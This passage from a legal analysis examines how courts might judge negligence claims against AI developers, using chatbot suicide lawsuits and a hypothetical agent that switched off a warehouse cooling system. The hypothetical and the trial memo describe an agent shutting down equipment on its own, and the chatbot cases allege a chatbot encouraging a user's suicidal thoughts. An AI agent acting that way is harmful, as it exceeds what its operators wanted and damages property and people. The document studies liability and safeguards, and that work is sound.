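A lawsuit asking a court to stop companies from developing more advanced models would be harder to decide. Company leaders' warnings about AI would be good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but much weaker evidence that stopping was the only reasonable response, because a halt would cost the companies and their customers far more than better testing. The judge might also have to consider conflicting estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which California's complaint largely avoids. Private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law could fail before a court reached those questions because, unlike the attorney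 general, they would have to show that the practice had cost them money or property.

### Chatbot cases and the missing ruling

Lawsuits over chatbots have raised negligence more directly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of an AI companion after her teenage son's suicide. She argued that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had left out protective features. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as automatically protected speech and let the key claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that the company had been careless. According to Hurwitz and Lu, news reports in January 2026 described settlements in *Garcia* and related suits, with undisclosed terms that still needed court approval.

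*Raine v. OpenAI*, another suicide case, was pending in California in July 2026. The family say that ChatGPT encouraged Mr Raine's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI should have had better protections for vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to seek help from crisis services. A court could treat this mainly as a dispute about whether those messages were an adequate precaution, without choosing between theories of alignment.

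No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer may rely on one group of AI safety experts when another group disagrees. Law Gazette reports that when Vos presented the Legal Statement, he said few AI liability cases had reached the courts. Settlements like the one in *Garcia* will slow the development of the law further. Hurwitz and Lu expect companies to change their practices anyway to reduce the risk of being sued, so lawyers and insurers may influence safety testing before judges do.

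## One disputed release judged under each legal test

The warehouse owner could win in one court and lose in another, even if both heard the same experts. No court has yet decided a claim like this, so the predictions below are inferences from earlier cases.

The answer depends on facts that the example hasn't yet specified. Suppose that about half the specialists who had studied the question, including some at universities and government institutes, would have released the agent. Before the release, the developer's safety team read the critics' papers and wrote down why it disagreed. The critics wanted another round of tests, in which the agent would work with industrial equipment. The tests would have cost $3 million, including the delay. After the accident, experts ran them on a saved copy of the agent and found the fault.

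On these facts, the parties would argue mainly about breach, because the owner should have little trouble establishing duty or causation. The developer need not have foreseen a warehouse of spoiled stock, since, as Choi writes, the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. The developer might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the Taskforce, in its January 2026 draft statement, thought courts would be slow to accept that argument. According to Deka Chambers, the final statement compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain either.

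### Five tests, one release

In England, the owner has to prove that no responsible body of specialists would have approved the release. The developer has no formal burden of proof, but in practice it needs experts who support it. It must also persuade the judge, who sits alone, that the *Bolam* test covers AI developers, and could cite the council's success in *Adams*. The owner would rely on *Bolitho* and argue that the supporters assumed, without anyone having checked, that an agent that behaved well with documents and email would also behave well with machinery. This criticism is serious, but the supporters could cite experiments in which alignment training carried over to unfamiliar situations, and judges seldom reject an opinion with some evidence behind it. The developer would probably win, even if the judge found the critics more convincing.

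A developer sued in Pennsylvania would have to prove that a considerable number of recognised and respected specialists supported its method, as *Jones v. Chidester* requires of doctors. A jury would decide whether the method had that support, and half the field would surely be enough. The owner would do better to argue that the defence does not cover software companies. American courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals, and Choi notes that they have also stopped deferring to architects and engineers. The judge would probably refuse the defence and let the jury decide the claim as ordinary negligence. If the judge did accept the developer as a professional, the owner might need a certificate signed by a member of the profession, which Choi writes that many states require before a malpractice claim can proceed. The field has so few employers that the owner could struggle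 to find anyone willing to sign.

In New South Wales, the developer has to prove under section 5O that it was practising a profession and that peers in Australia widely accepted what it did. A judge would usually decide both points. The owner would argue that most of the supporters work in California or London, and that few Australian companies have ever released such an agent. The developer would probably fail to prove wide acceptance unless enough Australian researchers had considered similar releases. Even if the defence failed, the owner would still have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

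Under ordinary negligence, the developer can show that its competitors released similar agents after similar tests, but this is only evidence of reasonable care and doesn't settle the question. The owner has to prove that a reasonable company would have run the extra tests. Suppose that 20,000 customers use the agent and that an accident of this kind costs $500,000 on average. If the critics think 1 customer in 1,000 will have such an accident, they expect 20 accidents and a loss of $10 million. If the supporters think 1 in 100,000 will, they expect a loss of $100,000. By the method used in the earlier two-camp example, the $3 million tests are worth running if the critics have at least a 29 per cent chance of being right.

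An American jury would not do this calculation, but the owner's lawyer could make the same argument in words, and the owner would probably win narrowly because half the field sides with the critics. The result depends on how good the tests were. If they had only an even chance of exposing the fault, the 29 per cent would rise to about 60. The owner would then lose on causation anyway, because proving causation requires better than even odds.

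The rule for manufacturers is the worst for the developer, because a court would hold the developer to an expert's knowledge of its product and expect it to run its own tests. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, would apply this rule to AI developers. The developer could reply that its own research gave it good reason to disagree with the critics, but it had not tested the agent on machinery, where the critics expected trouble. A jury would probably find for the owner. The developer might also argue that an AI model is not a product, a question Choi considers unsettled when teams of people keep managing a system after its release. That argument could defeat a strict liability claim, but it is a weak answer to a negligence claim.

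An owner who wins might not recover the whole loss from the developer. If the owner's staff ignored a temperature alarm for hours, an English court could reduce the damages, though Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce as saying that contributory negligence is "never a complete defence". The developer could also ask the customer to contribute to the damages if the customer had carelessly given the agent access to the cooling system.

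### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows which side is more likely to win when only one fact changes. It assumes that courts in Pennsylvania and New South Wales have accepted the developer as a professional, and that Australian specialists are divided in the same way as specialists elsewhere. Without those assumptions, the Pennsylvania and New South Wales columns would mostly repeat the ordinary negligence column.

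| Facts | England | Pennsylvania | New South Wales | Ordinary negligence | Manufacturer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated above | Developer | Developer | Developer | Owner, narrowly | Owner |
| Supporters are a small minority | Developer, less safely | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| All supporters work for developers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Owner | Owner |
| Staff dissented but reported nothing new | Developer | Developer | Developer | Owner | Owner |
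| Staff dissented and reported new failures | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Both camps accepted a cheap precaution | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Developer never considered the dispute | Developer | Developer | Developer | Owner | Owner |
| Developer was cautious and the caution did the harm | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Having only a few specialists on its side would hurt the developer most in Pennsylvania and New South Wales, where the test depends partly on how many experts support the decision. English courts set no minimum, so a dozen specialists could be enough, but the judge would probably examine their reasons more closely. Under ordinary negligence, having a dozen supporters among several hundred specialists would make it much harder for the developer to argue that the critics were probably wrong.

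If the supporters all worked for AI companies, no rule in England, Pennsylvania or New South Wales would clearly exclude them. The result could depend on how well they explained their reasoning and how many worked for the developer itself. Under ordinary negligence, their agreement would carry little more weight than custom.

The effect of written dissent depends on what the staff wrote. Suppose two engineers sent their managers a memo saying they agreed with the critics and thought the agent was not ready. The professional tests allow for disagreement among experts, so it matters little under them that two of the experts worked for the developer. An American jury deciding an ordinary negligence claim would take the memo more seriously and want to know why the managers had overruled the engineers.

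But suppose the memo also reported that the agent had twice switched off equipment during a private trial. In that case, the outside supporters approved the release without knowing about those failures. The developer would have to show them the memo and ask again, and if most changed their minds, the developer would lose its defence.

*Operational Agency* argues that safety logs and risk assessments create a duty to act on them, much as the availability of radios created a duty for tug owners to use them. That duty would be too broad if it covered every entry, since a large company's logs may contain thousands of minor warnings. The argument is reasonable for a memo about this fault that reached the people deciding on the release.

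Such memos can also make companies afraid to look for problems. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks. The duty to test only partly solves this, because it does little to encourage unusual research that only the company's own staff could do. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government institutions or neutral experts to investigate these risks before they cause harm.

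The owner would have a stronger case under every test if the developer had left out a cheap precaution that both camps accepted. Suppose all the experts agreed that a competent developer would make the agent ask a person before switching off equipment. The dispute about alignment training would then be irrelevant, because no body of specialists would support leaving that precaution out. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care for agents that is based on features like this, with checks at foreseeable high-risk steps. Its advantage is that a judge can see whether a feature was there.

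The developer could still contest causation by arguing that the customer's staff would have approved the shutdown without reading the request. Tobey notes that in American product cases a skilled professional who stands between the manufacturer and the user can break the chain of causation. A trained technician who approved a clearly worded request might break it here, but a busy office worker who approved fifty requests a day probably would not.

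If the developer had never considered the dispute, *Adams* would probably still protect it in England, though a judge who followed *Ebanks-Blake* instead could find for the owner. In New South Wales, experts can approve the release without approving how the developer made the decision. Under the rule for manufacturers, ignorance would not help, because the court would treat the developer as if it had read the critics' papers.

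Finally, suppose the developer followed the critics and made the agent wait for human approval before it changed any equipment settings. One night a compressor failed. The agent could have started the backup, but it waited for approval from an employee who was asleep, and the stock spoiled. The critics would now support the developer, which would probably win under all five tests. The developer might even owe no duty, since, as Choi notes, a passer-by need not rescue a stranger, though that argument would be weaker if the agent had been running the cooling system. The developer's case would be weakest under ordinary negligence and the manufacturer's duty, because the owner could argue that an exception for emergencies would have cost almost nothing and that the developer should have tested its safeguard too.

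### What a court can leave undecided

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* doubts that courts have the knowledge and resources to set clear standards while AI safety practices are still changing. This is a good reason to be wary of rulings on training methods, but courts could decide many claims without making such a ruling.

Suppose the developer's procedures required industrial tests for any agent with access to equipment, and a manager skipped them to meet a launch date. The court would have to decide what the procedures required, whether the manager had a good reason, and whether the tests would have exposed the fault. Breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligent, because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law does. But the developer would struggle to argue that the tests were pointless, because its own staff had made them compulsory.

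Other complaints also don't depend on the disputed science, and neither does most of California's case against OpenAI. The developer might have ignored customers' reports, left an alarm switched off or told buyers it had run tests when it hadn't. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) makes the related point that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the negligence may lie less in the output than in human decisions about design, testing and deployment.

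Causation can also end a case early. If experts ran the missing tests and the fault did not appear, a claim based on the failure to run them would fail whichever camp was right about alignment. Sometimes nobody can find out what a precaution would have achieved. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 asbestos case, the House of Lords allowed claimants to succeed by proving that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. Someone the agent injured might therefore be able to use it, but the owner of spoiled stock probably could not.

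The court would have to address the scientific dispute if the developer had followed its procedures, the two camps disagreed about every available precaution, and the owner's only complaint was that this kind of training was not good enough for an agent with access to machinery. The choice of legal test would matter most in that case. Even then, the judge or jury would only have to decide whether the evidence available at release justified expecting this agent to behave well with machinery.

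### The records that would matter

The developer's most useful documents would be those it wrote before the accident. A record of why it chose its training method should list the alternatives and the situations the tests left out, with the developer's reasons for expecting the agent to behave well in those situations. Outside specialists' opinions would carry more weight if they had reviewed this agent before its release, because nobody could then accuse them of inventing reasons for the trial.

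To prove that it took the critics seriously, the developer would need more than a list of their papers. Evidence that someone had tried to reproduce the main result on this agent, or had explained why it did not apply, would help much more. If staff disagreed, the record should show who answered them and on what evidence. If the reply mentioned only the launch date, the developer would be in a worse position than if no one had disagreed.

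Records from after the release could matter more than either. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce expects liability for autonomous acts to depend partly on how closely the developer or the business using the system supervised it, or should have. If three customers had reported in the previous month that the agent had switched off their equipment, the developer could no longer rely on researchers who had thought such a failure unlikely. The court would ask how quickly the developer had investigated, warned other customers or withdrawn the agent's access to machinery.

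The developer should also keep an exact copy of each version it releases, with its settings and a log of its actions. If an update had overwritten the version that switched off the cooling, neither side could run the missing tests on it, and an English court might resolve the doubt in the owner's favour.
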